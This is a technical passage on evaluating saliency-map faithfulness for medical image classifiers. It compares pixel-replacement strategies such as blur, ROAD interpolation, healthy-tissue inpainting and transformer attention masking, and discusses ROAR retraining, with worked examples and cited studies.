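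Poolpol and colleagues rescaled the intensities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then used −10 for black and +10 for white, both outside the range of any test scan. The lowest intensity in the scan is closer to what most people mean by blacking out. With that fill, the best map beat the random order by 0.153, nearly as much as with attention masking. The study is therefore strong evidence against fills outside the normal range, but much weaker evidence against dark fills in general.

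The choice of replacement also affected which method came first. Gradient Attention Rollout led narrowly with black, while Grad-CAM led with white and with the lowest intensity. The two tied with attention masking, although Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first 30% of the deletion (0.110 against 0.117).

Part of these two methods' advantage comes from targeting a specific diagnosis. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three diagnoses, the deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Two methods that use only attention weights, and so can't target a diagnosis, scored 0.407 and 0.413.

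The classifier got only 57% of the test scans right, and the study covers one task and one architecture. Poolpol and colleagues reply that a faithful map should reflect what a model does, even if the model is inaccurate. That is fair, but when a network's confidence starts low, its curves can't fall far, and the methods may rank differently on a better network. A wider gap between maps also doesn't prove by itself that a test is valid. The better argument for attention masking comes from Jain and colleagues, who found that a transformer behaved much the same with patches dropped, whether or not it had been trained that way.

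### Black, white and zero in a medical image

The colour used to fill a masked region can have a meaning in a medical image that it lacks in an ordinary photograph. In a chest X-ray, black usually means air, so a black patch at the edge of a lung could look like the pocket of air in a pneumothorax. Black can also be the empty background or the border left by collimation, where metal shutters narrowed the X-ray beam. A white patch can look like consolidation, in which fluid fills part of the lung. On a pathology slide, empty glass is white, and a solid black square resembles nothing in the classifier's training images.

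Setting pixels to zero can be even more confusing, because many pipelines rescale images before passing them to the network. Suppose the X-rays in a dataset have an average brightness of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 60. After rescaling, true black is −2 and zero is a mid-grey that looks like soft tissue. With the same rescaling, the −10 in the breast MRI study would correspond to a brightness of −480. On the standard CT scale, zero is the density of water, so a zero-filled hole in a lung looks like fluid. The auditor should convert a few masked images back to ordinary brightness and look at them before running any tests.

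The edges of a mask also matter, because tissue rarely has perfectly straight borders, while pacemakers and side markers do. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) warn that blur, noise and grey fills can add implausible anatomy or even apparent signs of disease. In their mammogram experiments, the regions that mattered most to the classifier lay around the margins of masses, and a hole with a crisp outline puts a new margin into healthy breast tissue. The same group repeats the warning in *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020). Both papers fill the holes by inpainting, which generates tissue to match the surroundings.

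A black fill also has no effect on the black background that makes up much of a brain MRI. Many steps of a random deletion order fall on this background, so the classifier's output stays high for longer, and a map that merely outlines the head will score better. Restricting the random order to patches that contain tissue makes the comparison fairer.

Masking may do more damage to medical images than to photographs, but this is less certain. *SVD-Fusion CAM* argues that it does, because the local texture of an MRI carries the diagnosis. Its evidence is a comparison of deletion scores on 180 brain scans and 180 photographs. The finely detailed version of its new method scored 0.510 on the scans, worse than the coarser version's 0.453, while the two were nearly equal on the photographs (0.349 and 0.353). The paper attributes the poor score to the test, arguing that scattered deletions disrupt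 a scan less than one solid hole does.

That explanation may be right, but it excuses the method the paper is promoting, and nobody measured how much the masked scans differed from ordinary ones. The detailed map may have been less faithful on MRI. It got the best insertion score on the scans, but insertion also shows the network incomplete images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes nearly the opposite claim about photographs, that scattered random deletions can disrupt a prediction more than orderly ones because the network reacts to the pattern of holes. Either claim could be true of a particular classifier, which is a good reason to test the one being studied.

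### Checking whether the mask is to blame

The most direct check is to mask an equal area of tissue that shouldn't affect the output. Suppose an auditor covers a lung lesion and the output falls from 0.90 to 0.40. The auditor then places a mask with the same shape and fill over healthy lung on the other side. If the output falls to 0.45, the first result is almost no evidence that the classifier relied on the lesion. If it stays at 0.88, the classifier probably did rely on the lesion.

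The classifier's output can drop under a control mask for two reasons, so the auditor should try the mask in several positions. If the output drops by a similar amount wherever the mask goes, the mask itself is probably the cause. If it drops only when the mask covers one corner of the film, the classifier may be using something in that corner.

Major and colleagues ran a version of this check on 334 mammograms with masses and 778 healthy ones. The classifier's AUROC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 after they inpainted randomly placed holes in healthy tissue, and 0.83 after they inpainted tissue in the masses, with both inpainting results averaged over ten runs. Inpainting healthy tissue therefore did little harm. They take the larger drop for masses as a sign that the inpainting worked as intended, but 0.83 is still high if the masses were supposedly removed. The holes may have left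 parts of the masses visible, or the classifier may have been using something else. They don't report matching the area of the holes in the two conditions, which an auditor should do.

The next check is to repeat the test with a different fill for the deleted regions. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) compared 40 ways of removing parts of an image and found that the choice often changed which saliency method ranked best. In one example, Integrated Gradients ranked first of three methods when the fill came from random training images and last when a generative model filled the gaps. When the least important parts were deleted first, it ranked last with the training-image fill and first with the generative fill.

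Blücher and colleagues got consistent rankings across all 40 methods of filling in deleted pixels by combining two orders of deletion, most relevant first and least relevant first, into one measure. This supports reporting the gap between insertion and deletion scores, which also uses both orders. However, their result only applies to the ranking of heatmaps. If an auditor's conclusion about the classifier itself changes with the fill, the auditor should report that it does instead of choosing the more convincing curve. Agreement between black, white and grey fills is weak support for a conclusion, since all three leave the same hard edges. At least one test should use a different kind of replacement, such as inpainting or attention masking.

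To find out which way the masks push the output, the auditor can mask healthy images and count the false positives. If a classifier flags 10 of 200 healthy X-rays before masking and 70 after it, the masks are creating signs of disease. To test for the opposite error, the auditor can mask diseased images while leaving the lesion visible, and count how many the classifier now classifies as healthy. Both counts must use the classifier's normal threshold. AUROC stays the same if the masks lower every output by an equal amount, so it can fail to reveal the problem.

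Sridhar and colleagues use a summary of this kind that Jain and colleagues introduced. It compares how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on whole images. If m(c) is the share of masked images that the classifier puts in class c, and w(c) is the share of whole images, then

bias = Σ m(c) × ln[m(c) / w(c)]

with the sum taken over all classes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions departs from another, and it is zero when the two match. If a classifier finds tumours in 50% of whole scans but only 20% of masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.4) + 0.8 × ln(1.6), or about 0.19. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a value near zero doesn't prove that individual predictions survived. Some of the change is also legitimate if the masks covered real lesions, which is why the masks should avoid them. It is best to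 calculate the figure separately at each step of the deletion curve.

The last check measures how unusual the masked images look to the network. Just before its output, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers, its features. The auditor records these features, h, for the training images and finds their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how they vary together. The distance of a new image from the training set is then

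d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the average for the training images, adjusted for how those features vary and correlate. If 5% of ordinary test images lie beyond a certain distance, but 80% do after a fifth of their pixels are masked, there is little reason to trust the rest of the deletion curve.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives every altered image an "inlier score" and uses it to adjust the saliency map. Blücher and colleagues scored how reliably a model can handle masked images and found that test set-ups with similar scores tended to rank saliency methods the same way.

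A large distance from the training set suggests that the mask is distorting the result, but a small distance doesn't rule this out. If a white square looks enough like consolidation, the network will place the masked X-ray among the genuine pneumonia cases, at a normal distance from the training set. Counting false positives on masked healthy images would reveal that error.

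## Choosing what replaces the removed pixels

A replacement has to remove the evidence in an area and still leave an image the network can process normally, but these aims conflict. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tried 11 replacements on everyday photographs, including flat colours, noise and shuffled pixels. They measured the information removed by the drop in the network's raw outputs, and the strangeness of the altered photograph by its distance from the most similar training image. The replacements that removed more information also produced stranger photographs, and none did well on both measures.

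An auditor therefore has to decide which error matters less for the question being asked. The main replacements are flat values, blur, noise, interpolation and generated tissue. With transformers, the auditor can instead leave the patch out.

### Flat and average values

Replacing the removed pixels with a single value takes almost no computation and works with any classifier. Because black, white and zero can all resemble disease or anatomy, many researchers use an average instead. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026), for example, uses the average colour of the training set for both deletion and insertion.

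If the removed pixels are replaced with an average brightness, the replacement value depends on which pixels are averaged. Suppose black background takes up 60% of a mammogram and the breast has an average brightness of 120. The average over the whole image is 48, much darker than breast tissue, so the auditor should average over the breast alone.

Filling each region with its own average is a poor choice. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring over segments of a photograph, and filling segments with their own averages hid less from the network than any single colour did. The problem was worse with smaller segments because they are already nearly uniform. An area of consolidation on an X-ray would remain a white patch if it were filled with its own average.

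Another option is to replace each removed pixel with its average value across the healthy training images. This works best when the images are aligned, such as brain scans that software has matched to a template. It works less well for mammograms, because breasts differ so much in shape that the average image is blurred.

In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tried this healthy average, the image's own average and the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values. They used chest X-rays, brain MRI and pressure recordings from the oesophagus. The results changed with the fill, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing among them.

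Geiger and colleagues also tested a heatmap from which they had erased everything outside the experts' outline of the disease. Deleting pixels in the order it ranked them did not consistently produce the fastest drop in confidence, so they stopped using deletion to judge whether a heatmap is medically meaningful. The result might interest an auditor more, because the classifier may have been using something outside the outline. However, the replacement pixels may instead have distorted the test, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

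### Blur

A blurred fill replaces the removed pixels with those from a blurred copy of the same image. It takes little compute and keeps the brightness plausible, but it relies on the evidence being in fine detail, which is true of only some diseases.

If a round opacity has radius r and the blur is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the share of its contrast that survives at the centre is

1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²)

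Geiger and colleagues made some of their 512-pixel-wide heatmaps using reference images blurred with a σ of 20 pixels. With this blur, a nodule 10 pixels across keeps 3% of its contrast, but an area of consolidation 80 pixels across keeps 86%. Because the blur leaves most of the consolidation visible, an auditor could easily be misled into thinking that a classifier ignores it.

Blur can also leave a shortcut in place. A blurred side marker is illegible but still shows as a bright smudge in the same corner, which may be enough for a network to recognise the hospital. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) mix the blurred copy with a heavily distorted one to make any textures and colours that survive the blur less useful to the network. Their distortions include warps, colour changes and flips, but flips are risky on a chest X-ray because they put the heart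 on the wrong side.

### Noise

Random noise removes both outlines and fine detail. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* matches the noise to the image:

fill = mean of the image + standard deviation of the image × Gaussian noise

The patch then has the right overall brightness and contrast, but it still looks like static because each pixel is independent of its neighbours, unlike in real tissue. The classifier in that work was trained on noise-filled images, so its results don't show how an ordinary classifier would react.

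Noise is a particularly bad choice when the diagnosis depends on texture, or when the suspected shortcut is the scanner's own noise. In the second case, the fill replaces one noise pattern with another. An auditor who uses noise should average the results over several random draws.

### ROAD's noisy linear interpolation

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, designed ROAD so that a network can't easily tell which pixels are missing, because the outline of a flat fill can itself give away the label. It works as follows:

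1. Leave all the remaining pixels unchanged.
2. For each missing pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, so the weights add up to 1.
3. Solve all the equations together, because a missing pixel's neighbours may also be missing.
4. Add a little random noise to each solution, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Without it, a network could learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbours.

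Diagonal neighbours get half the weight because they are two steps away on the pixel grid. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so a computer can solve the system quickly even when thousands of pixels are missing.

Suppose a mammogram has a tiny bright calcification two pixels wide, with a brightness of 200, on the border between darker and lighter tissue. The auditor deletes both pixels, a and b:

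| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Row 2 | 60 | a | b | 90 |
| Row 3 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The two equations are

a = (60 + 60 + 60 + b)/6 + (60 + 90 + 60 + 90)/12 = 55 + b/6

b = (90 + 90 + 90 + a)/6 + (60 + 90 + 60 + 90)/12 = 70 + a/6

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = 68.6 and b = 81.4. The calcification is gone, and brightness now changes gradually across the border between the tissues. If the heatmap had marked only pixel a, b would have stayed at 200 and a would have been filled with 88.3. This fill is brighter because it is calculated partly from b, which would still show the calcification.

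The noise level needs adjusting to the image. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 is about 26 grey levels on a 0–255 scale, twice the difference between a and b. On a smooth X-ray background, noise that strong would stand out.

Interpolation works well only for small gaps. Before noise is added, every filled pixel lies between the darkest and brightest pixels around the gap, so the fill can't contain a spot brighter than its surroundings. It can't create texture either. If an auditor removes a whole lung, the surrounding pixels belong mostly to the chest wall, heart and diaphragm, which are brighter than air. The fill is then smooth and pale, and could be mistaken for a lung full of fluid.

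The method also needs some original pixels to work from, so the curve can't reach 100% removal. Rong and colleagues stopped at 90%. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) removes at most a sixteenth of each image of a manufactured object. It spaces the steps logarithmically, starting from 1/262,144 of the image. This spacing would also suit lesions as small as microaneurysms.

### How much ROAD saves, and whether its rankings agree

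On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny everyday photographs, ROAR took 3,903 seconds to evaluate one saliency method and ROAD took 33, or 99% less time. ROAD is faster entirely because it doesn't retrain the model. A flat fill without retraining took 18 seconds, so ROAD's interpolation nearly doubles the running time.

The argument for skipping retraining is that, with a good enough fill, retraining hardly changes the ranking of the saliency methods. Rong and colleagues compared rankings of eight methods using Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table also includes their results for Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes.

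| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, flat fill | CIFAR-10, interpolation | Food-101, flat fill | Food-101, interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Both removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Both removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

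The results on both datasets support skipping retraining, but they don't both show better agreement between removal orders. On Food-101 without retraining, which is how an auditor would use ROAD, agreement disappeared. Rong and colleagues point out that the curves on Food-101 often lie close together, so small differences can reorder the methods. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a map can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

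Rong and colleagues also filled the gaps with a generative network, which hid the missing pixels best on CIFAR-10, but without retraining, the agreement between removal orders was −0.07 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Food-101. Neither dataset is medical, so an auditor should check that ROAD can distinguish a saliency map from a random order on medical images before relying on the method.

### Inpainting with healthy-looking tissue

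An inpainting network that has learned only from healthy patients should replace a lesion with healthy tissue.

Major and colleagues trained such a network on healthy mammograms, each with up to 400 holes of 8 × 8 pixels cut into it. At each layer, the network's filters use only the known pixels and scale up the result to make up for the missing ones. A position counts as known in the next layer if the filter covered at least one known pixel there, so the hole closes from the edge inwards. The training holes covered less than a tenth of each image, so there is no reason to trust the network to fill in half a breast. Lenis and colleagues extended the approach to chest X-rays.

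Newer work uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained one on mammograms that radiologists had graded as free of findings. To remove a lesion, they fill a box around it with noise, then remove the noise over 500 steps. At each step, they replace everything outside the box with the original mammogram, adding noise to match that step, so that the new tissue fits its surroundings.

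A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 of these images and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The generated images scored slightly lower for realism and for how healthy the tissue in the box looked. In a second study with six radiologists, the ratings fell as the filled area grew.

Automatic measures can overstate the quality of this kind of fill. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of real and generated images (lower is better), was 10.1 for whole mammograms and 37.7 for the boxes alone. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the second is the better guide to the fill's quality because most of a whole mammogram is untouched.

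Garcia and colleagues made the images as extra training data and didn't compare a classifier's output on each mammogram before and after the fill. They generated the images at 512 × 512 pixels and then enlarged them to 1,520 × 912, which blurs fine detail outside the box as well. For a fair comparison, an auditor would have to shrink and enlarge the original mammogram in the same way.

Inpainting takes far more computing power and labour to set up than the other options. Garcia and colleagues trained their model on a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and someone has to outline each lesion. Weng and colleagues remove pacemakers and chest drains without outlining them. They use a separate classifier, trained to recognise the device, to steer the diffusion model towards an image without it. The method repeatedly compares the emerging image with the original, keeps the changes where the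 two differ most and restores everything else. It is about 20 times faster than comparable methods, mainly because it estimates the finished image directly at each step instead of generating it in full.

### How a generator can mislead an audit

A generator may put back what the auditor removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the auditor deletes some of the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. It may also put snow where the dog was if the auditor deletes the dog, which gives the classifier more of the cue it relies on.

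The same thing can happen on an X-ray. If the mask covers only the middle of a chest drain, the likeliest content between the two visible ends is more drain. If it covers only the centre of an area of consolidation, the likeliest content inside the hazy rim is more haze. Training the fill model on X-rays of healthy patients makes it less likely to restore the consolidation, but it can still restore markers, because healthy X-rays also have metal tokens in the corner. The mask should extend past the visible edge of whatever it removes, and someone other than the auditor should check a sample of the filled images for traces of the removed object or finding.

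The fill may also carry traces of the hospital where the generator was trained. The generator learns that hospital's noise and contrast processing and adds them to images from other hospitals. Bender and colleagues could identify a photoacoustic machine from about 1% of an image, so even a small fill could matter. If filling a lung with tissue in the style of a low-prevalence hospital lowers the pneumonia output, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on the lung. One check is to train a network to recognise the hospital, as Zech and colleagues did, and see whether its predictions change when the generator fills healthy areas.

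Some generators use a disease classifier to guide their output. One of the two that Geiger and colleagues built adjusts its image until their classifier labels it healthy. This is a reasonable way to find out what would change a classifier's output, but it is circular in a deletion test, because the disease score is bound to fall whatever the classifier relies on. Auditors should prefer generators like their other one, which doesn't use the classifier.

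Generators also add features that were not in the original image. Rong and colleagues' generator added new patterns to a dog's coat, and it produced obvious artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. In a medical image, an added shadow could look like a lesion.

### Dropping patches from a transformer

A vision transformer updates its description of each patch by taking a weighted average of information from all the patches. Attention masking sets the weight of a removed patch to zero. If s(i, j) is the score that determines how much patch i draws on patch j, the weight is

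w(i, j) = exp[s(i, j)] / Σ exp[s(i, k)]

where the sum runs over every patch k. Setting s(i, j) to minus infinity for a removed patch j makes its weight zero, and the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1. If three patches had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the auditor removes the first, the other two end up with 0.6 and 0.4. The masking has to apply in every layer, or the removed content will reach the output through its neighbours.

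Leaving the removed patches out of a transformer's input adds almost no computing and needs no fill colour. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a vendor may not allow. It also assumes that the transformer can handle missing patches. The evidence for that comes mainly from Jain and colleagues' work on photographs, though Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI results also support it.

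Attention masking can only remove whole patches, often 16 pixels wide, so it can't separate a thin pacemaker wire from the surrounding lung. It doesn't work for purely convolutional networks. Some hybrid models run convolutions before they form patches, so each patch already contains information from neighbouring patches.

Leaving a patch out is also different from making it look normal. Suppose a small opacity lies in an otherwise healthy lung. Removing the healthy patches shifts their weight onto the remaining ones, including the opacity, so the pneumonia output may rise. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had treated the healthy lung as evidence against pneumonia.

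### Every replacement asks a different question

Suppose a classifier's output is a weighted sum of the brightness of two pixels. Pixel A has brightness 0.5 and weight 3, and pixel B has brightness 0.9 and weight 1. Turning A black lowers the output by 1.5 and turning B black lowers it by 0.9, so a good heatmap should rank A first. If the replacement is a mid-grey of 0.5 instead, changing A has no effect and changing B lowers the output by 0.4, so B should rank first. Both rankings are right because they measure the effects of different replacements.

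Picard and colleagues prove more generally that the best saliency method depends on the replacement, even for a classifier that only adds up weighted pixels. Setting pixels to zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the pixel's brightness. When the replacement adds random noise to the existing pixel, only the weight matters.

A flat fill tests how the classifier would respond if the area were blank, and a blur tests how it would respond without the fine detail. Interpolation tests how it would respond if the area only continued its surroundings. Attention masking tests how it would respond with no information about the area.

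Inpainting shows how the classifier's output would change if the removed area looked typical, and what counts as typical depends on the generator's training images. A generator trained on all patients fills the gap with whatever usually accompanies the rest of the image, which may well be more fluid if the other lung is full of it. With a generator trained on healthy patients, the test instead measures how the output would change if the area were healthy.

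For some diseases, only the last question makes sense. In a pneumothorax, part of the evidence is the absence of normal lung markings. Blank pixels can't remove that evidence, so the auditor has to fill the region with healthy lung. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose that a reference image in medicine should contain nothing the classifier detects as evidence of the disease, be a plausible medical image, and stay close to the original.

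Picard and colleagues suggest a blank fill tailored to each network. They adjust an image until the features just before the network's output are all zero, then use pieces of that image as the fill. On photographs, this offered a better trade-off than the other 11 replacements. The fill doesn't resemble a clinical image, so it might suit grading heatmaps but can't show what the network would output if the patient were healthy.

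### Which replacements to use

The pairs in this table follow from how each replacement fails. They are a starting point, since no head-to-head trial on medical images supports them.

| Images | Classifier | Audit question | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Transformer | Is the heatmap faithful? | Attention masking | ROAD, for small areas |
| Retinal photographs | Convolutional | Is the heatmap faithful for tiny lesions? | ROAD, in logarithmic steps | Average colour of the retina |
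| Mammograms | Convolutional | Does the output depend on the mass? | Healthy inpainting | Average brightness of the breast |
| Brain MRI | Convolutional | Does the output depend on the tumour? | Healthy inpainting | Healthy average, after alignment |
| Chest X-rays | Convolutional | Does the output depend on a corner marker? | Interpolation with weak noise | Inpainting by a generator trained on X-rays without markers |
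| Chest X-rays | Convolutional | Does the output depend on the lungs? | Average brightness of the chest | Healthy average, after alignment |
| Chest X-rays | Transformer | Does the output depend on a chest drain? | Inpainting without the drain | Attention masking |

Before seeing any results, an auditor should choose at least two replacements that fail in different ways. The report should show the scores for each replacement side by side. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills, which is better than relying on one fill but hides any disagreement between them. For example, a heatmap that scores 0.20 with one fill and 0.60 with another averages 0.40, which is not close to either score.

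An auditor who combines deletion and insertion into one score, as Blücher and colleagues did, still needs a second replacement. When Picard and colleagues tested a combined score with 12 saliency methods and ten replacements, the methods' rankings still changed with the replacement. They suspect that Blücher's study lacked replacements that remove a lot of information.

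## Retraining after removal

Instead of looking for a replacement that the existing classifier can handle, ROAR trains a new network on images with the same kind of gaps. The procedure is:

1. Take the finished classifier and compute a saliency map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Rank each image's pixels from most to least salient.
3. Choose a removal level, such as 10%, and replace that share of the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour.
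4. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images, starting from random weights.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there are five networks, and average their results.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at the other levels. Hooker and colleagues used 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%.
8. Run steps 3 to 7 again with a random order and with an edge filter.

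A map does well if removing pixels in its order lowers accuracy more than removing them in random order. For a rare disease, AUROC is a better measure than accuracy, because a network that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate when 1% of them are ill. Computing the map for the same diagnosis in every image, including the healthy ones, is also safer, because if the map explains each image's own label, the choice of removed pixels can reveal that label.

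### The number of training runs

Testing one saliency map against a random order and an edge filter takes 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 training runs, plus five on the intact images. If one run on a hospital's X-ray archive takes ten hours on a graphics processor, the 80 runs take 33 days. Testing six maps against the same random order and edge filter takes 205 runs, or 85 days. A classifier that covers 14 diagnoses produces 14 different maps of each X-ray, so testing one saliency method on all of them takes 405 runs, even if they share the random order and edge filter.

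The maps add to the computation because ROAR requires them for the training images too. Hooker and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients in 25 steps, which would take 2.5 million passes through the network for 100,000 X-rays. Averaging over 15 noisy copies of each image, as they did for some methods, would raise this to 37.5 million.

The ROAR study trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. *IROF* (2020) proposes a test that needs less computation. It leaves out ROAR because running ROAR on the methods it compares would have taken an estimated 241 days on eight graphics processors.

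Training fewer models per condition saves time but makes small differences harder to detect. Suppose the AUROC varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. A difference between two removal orders then has to be about 0.015 to be distinguishable from this variation with five runs per condition, or about 0.023 with three. Repeated runs measure only the variation due to training, so the auditor still has to resample patients to account for the limited test set.

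### The 16-feature example

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each case consists of 16 numbers, the features, generated as

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

Here z is a random number, and the label is positive when z is above zero. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four features contain information about the label. A second random number, η, is unrelated to the label but enters all 16 features through the vector d, typically at about ten times the strength of the signal. The last term adds a little noise.

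"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports an experiment with a linear model in which features were removed in the correct order, in a random order and in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly under the worst order, so that ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed, which showed that the ranking was bad.

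A version with three features shows why:

x₁ = 0.1z + η

x₂ = 0.2z + η

x₃ = η

The third feature, x₃, contains no information about the label, but a model can still use it to cancel the noise, because x₂ − x₃ = 0.2z. If the auditor replaces x₃ with its average of zero, this model is left with 0.2z + η and gets only 56% of cases right. A retrained model can use x₂ − x₁ = 0.1z instead, which is right every time.

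Hooker and colleagues treat the drop without retraining as an error, which is right if the aim is to find features that contain information about the label. But the original model did depend on x₃. A chest X-ray classifier could similarly use the background to estimate the exposure and adjust for it when assessing the lungs. Deleting the background would then make that classifier less accurate, while a retrained one might not need it.

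### The 2018 results on everyday photographs

On ImageNet, most basic saliency methods did no better than a random ordering of pixels. The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained after either removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels or keeping only the top-ranked 10%. Networks trained on intact photographs scored 76.68%.

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
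|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 67.63% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 70.38% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 71.03% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09% | 63.25% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 53.38% |

The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and Guided Backprop is a filtered version of it. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradient over noisy copies of the photograph, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradient over those copies. These two methods did far better than the others on the removal test. When the photographs kept only the top-ranked pixels, however, VarGrad did ten points worse than a random ranking, and Integrated Gradients did almost seven points better than random. Hooker and colleagues gave more weight to removal because it separated the methods more clearly.

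In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the worse-than-random results on three smaller datasets. They attribute much of the poor performance to negative scores, which many maps give to some pixels. ROAR removes those pixels last, although they can be highly informative.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes pneumonia from heart failure, and a hazy patch raises the logit for pneumonia by 1 and the logit for heart failure by 2. If the logits were equal without the patch, adding it lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.50 to 0.27. The patch therefore gets a negative score in a map for pneumonia, even though it is also evidence of pneumonia. If each map explains the image's own diagnosis, ROAR leaves the haze in the pneumonia images and removes it early from the heart-failure images. Haze then appears only in the pneumonia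 images used for retraining, which makes it a better clue to the diagnosis than it was before.

The remedy is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Squaring the scores gives the same ranking, and when Hooker and colleagues did this to the basic maps, the maps became slightly better than random. That supports the explanation but doesn't account for the much larger lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, part of which may reflect a bias in ROAR towards blurry maps. The 2018 ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a saliency method today.

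### What a retrained network can show

If accuracy falls after removal and retraining, the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels can't replace. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the same information exists elsewhere in the image. Both conclusions are about the dataset. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fall also means the original model very likely used the removed pixels, but this doesn't always follow.

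Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a map can get a better ROAR score while losing all information about the model. In their example, an image has two pixels and only the first determines the label. A map that always marks the first pixel scores better than one that varies with the model. The medical equivalent would be a template that marks the lungs on every X-ray. If the lungs hold most of the information about pneumonia, the template would score well on ROAR even when the audited classifier relies entirely on a side marker.

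The opposite error happens when a shortcut exists in two copies. Suppose most of the pneumonia cases in a dataset come from one scanner, which prints a marker in the corner of the X-ray and also leaves a faint pattern along the border. The hospital's classifier uses the marker and the lungs but not the border. An auditor deletes each trace, with and without retraining, and gets these invented AUROCs:

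| Removed | Existing classifier | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Marker | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Border pattern | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Marker and border pattern | 0.72 | 0.75 |

When the marker is removed, the existing classifier's performance drops by 0.18, while the retrained network recovers by learning the border pattern. Covering the marker and retraining would therefore not fix the classifier's dependence on the scanner. That dependence shows up in the retrained networks only when both the marker and the border pattern are removed.

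Something similar could explain a result from Nauta and colleagues, who replaced the coloured patches in their skin images with inpainted skin and retrained the classifier. Overall performance hardly changed, and they conclude that the images contain enough other patterns to make the diagnosis. The result doesn't show whether those patterns are signs of cancer or further shortcuts.

Medical images often contain duplicate information because neighbouring pixels are so alike. The survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) warns that ROAR can misjudge features when a few of a correlated group are enough for a correct prediction. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, consider the extreme case in which any one of several pixels is enough. Accuracy then falls only once all of those pixels are removed, so ROAR can't distinguish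 an attribution map that ranks the strongest of them first from one that ranks it last.

### Recomputing the map after each removal

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) proposes recursive ROAR to deal with duplicated information. After removing the top 10% and retraining, they compute a new map from the retrained network, remove the next 10% according to that map, and repeat without restoring anything. In the scanner example, the first map marks the corner. The next network learns the border pattern, so a faithful map of that network marks the border, which is removed in the following round.

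In the test on the 16-feature data, the weights of a fitted linear model determined the feature ranking. Ordinary ROAR did worse than the correct order, while recursive ROAR matched it exactly.

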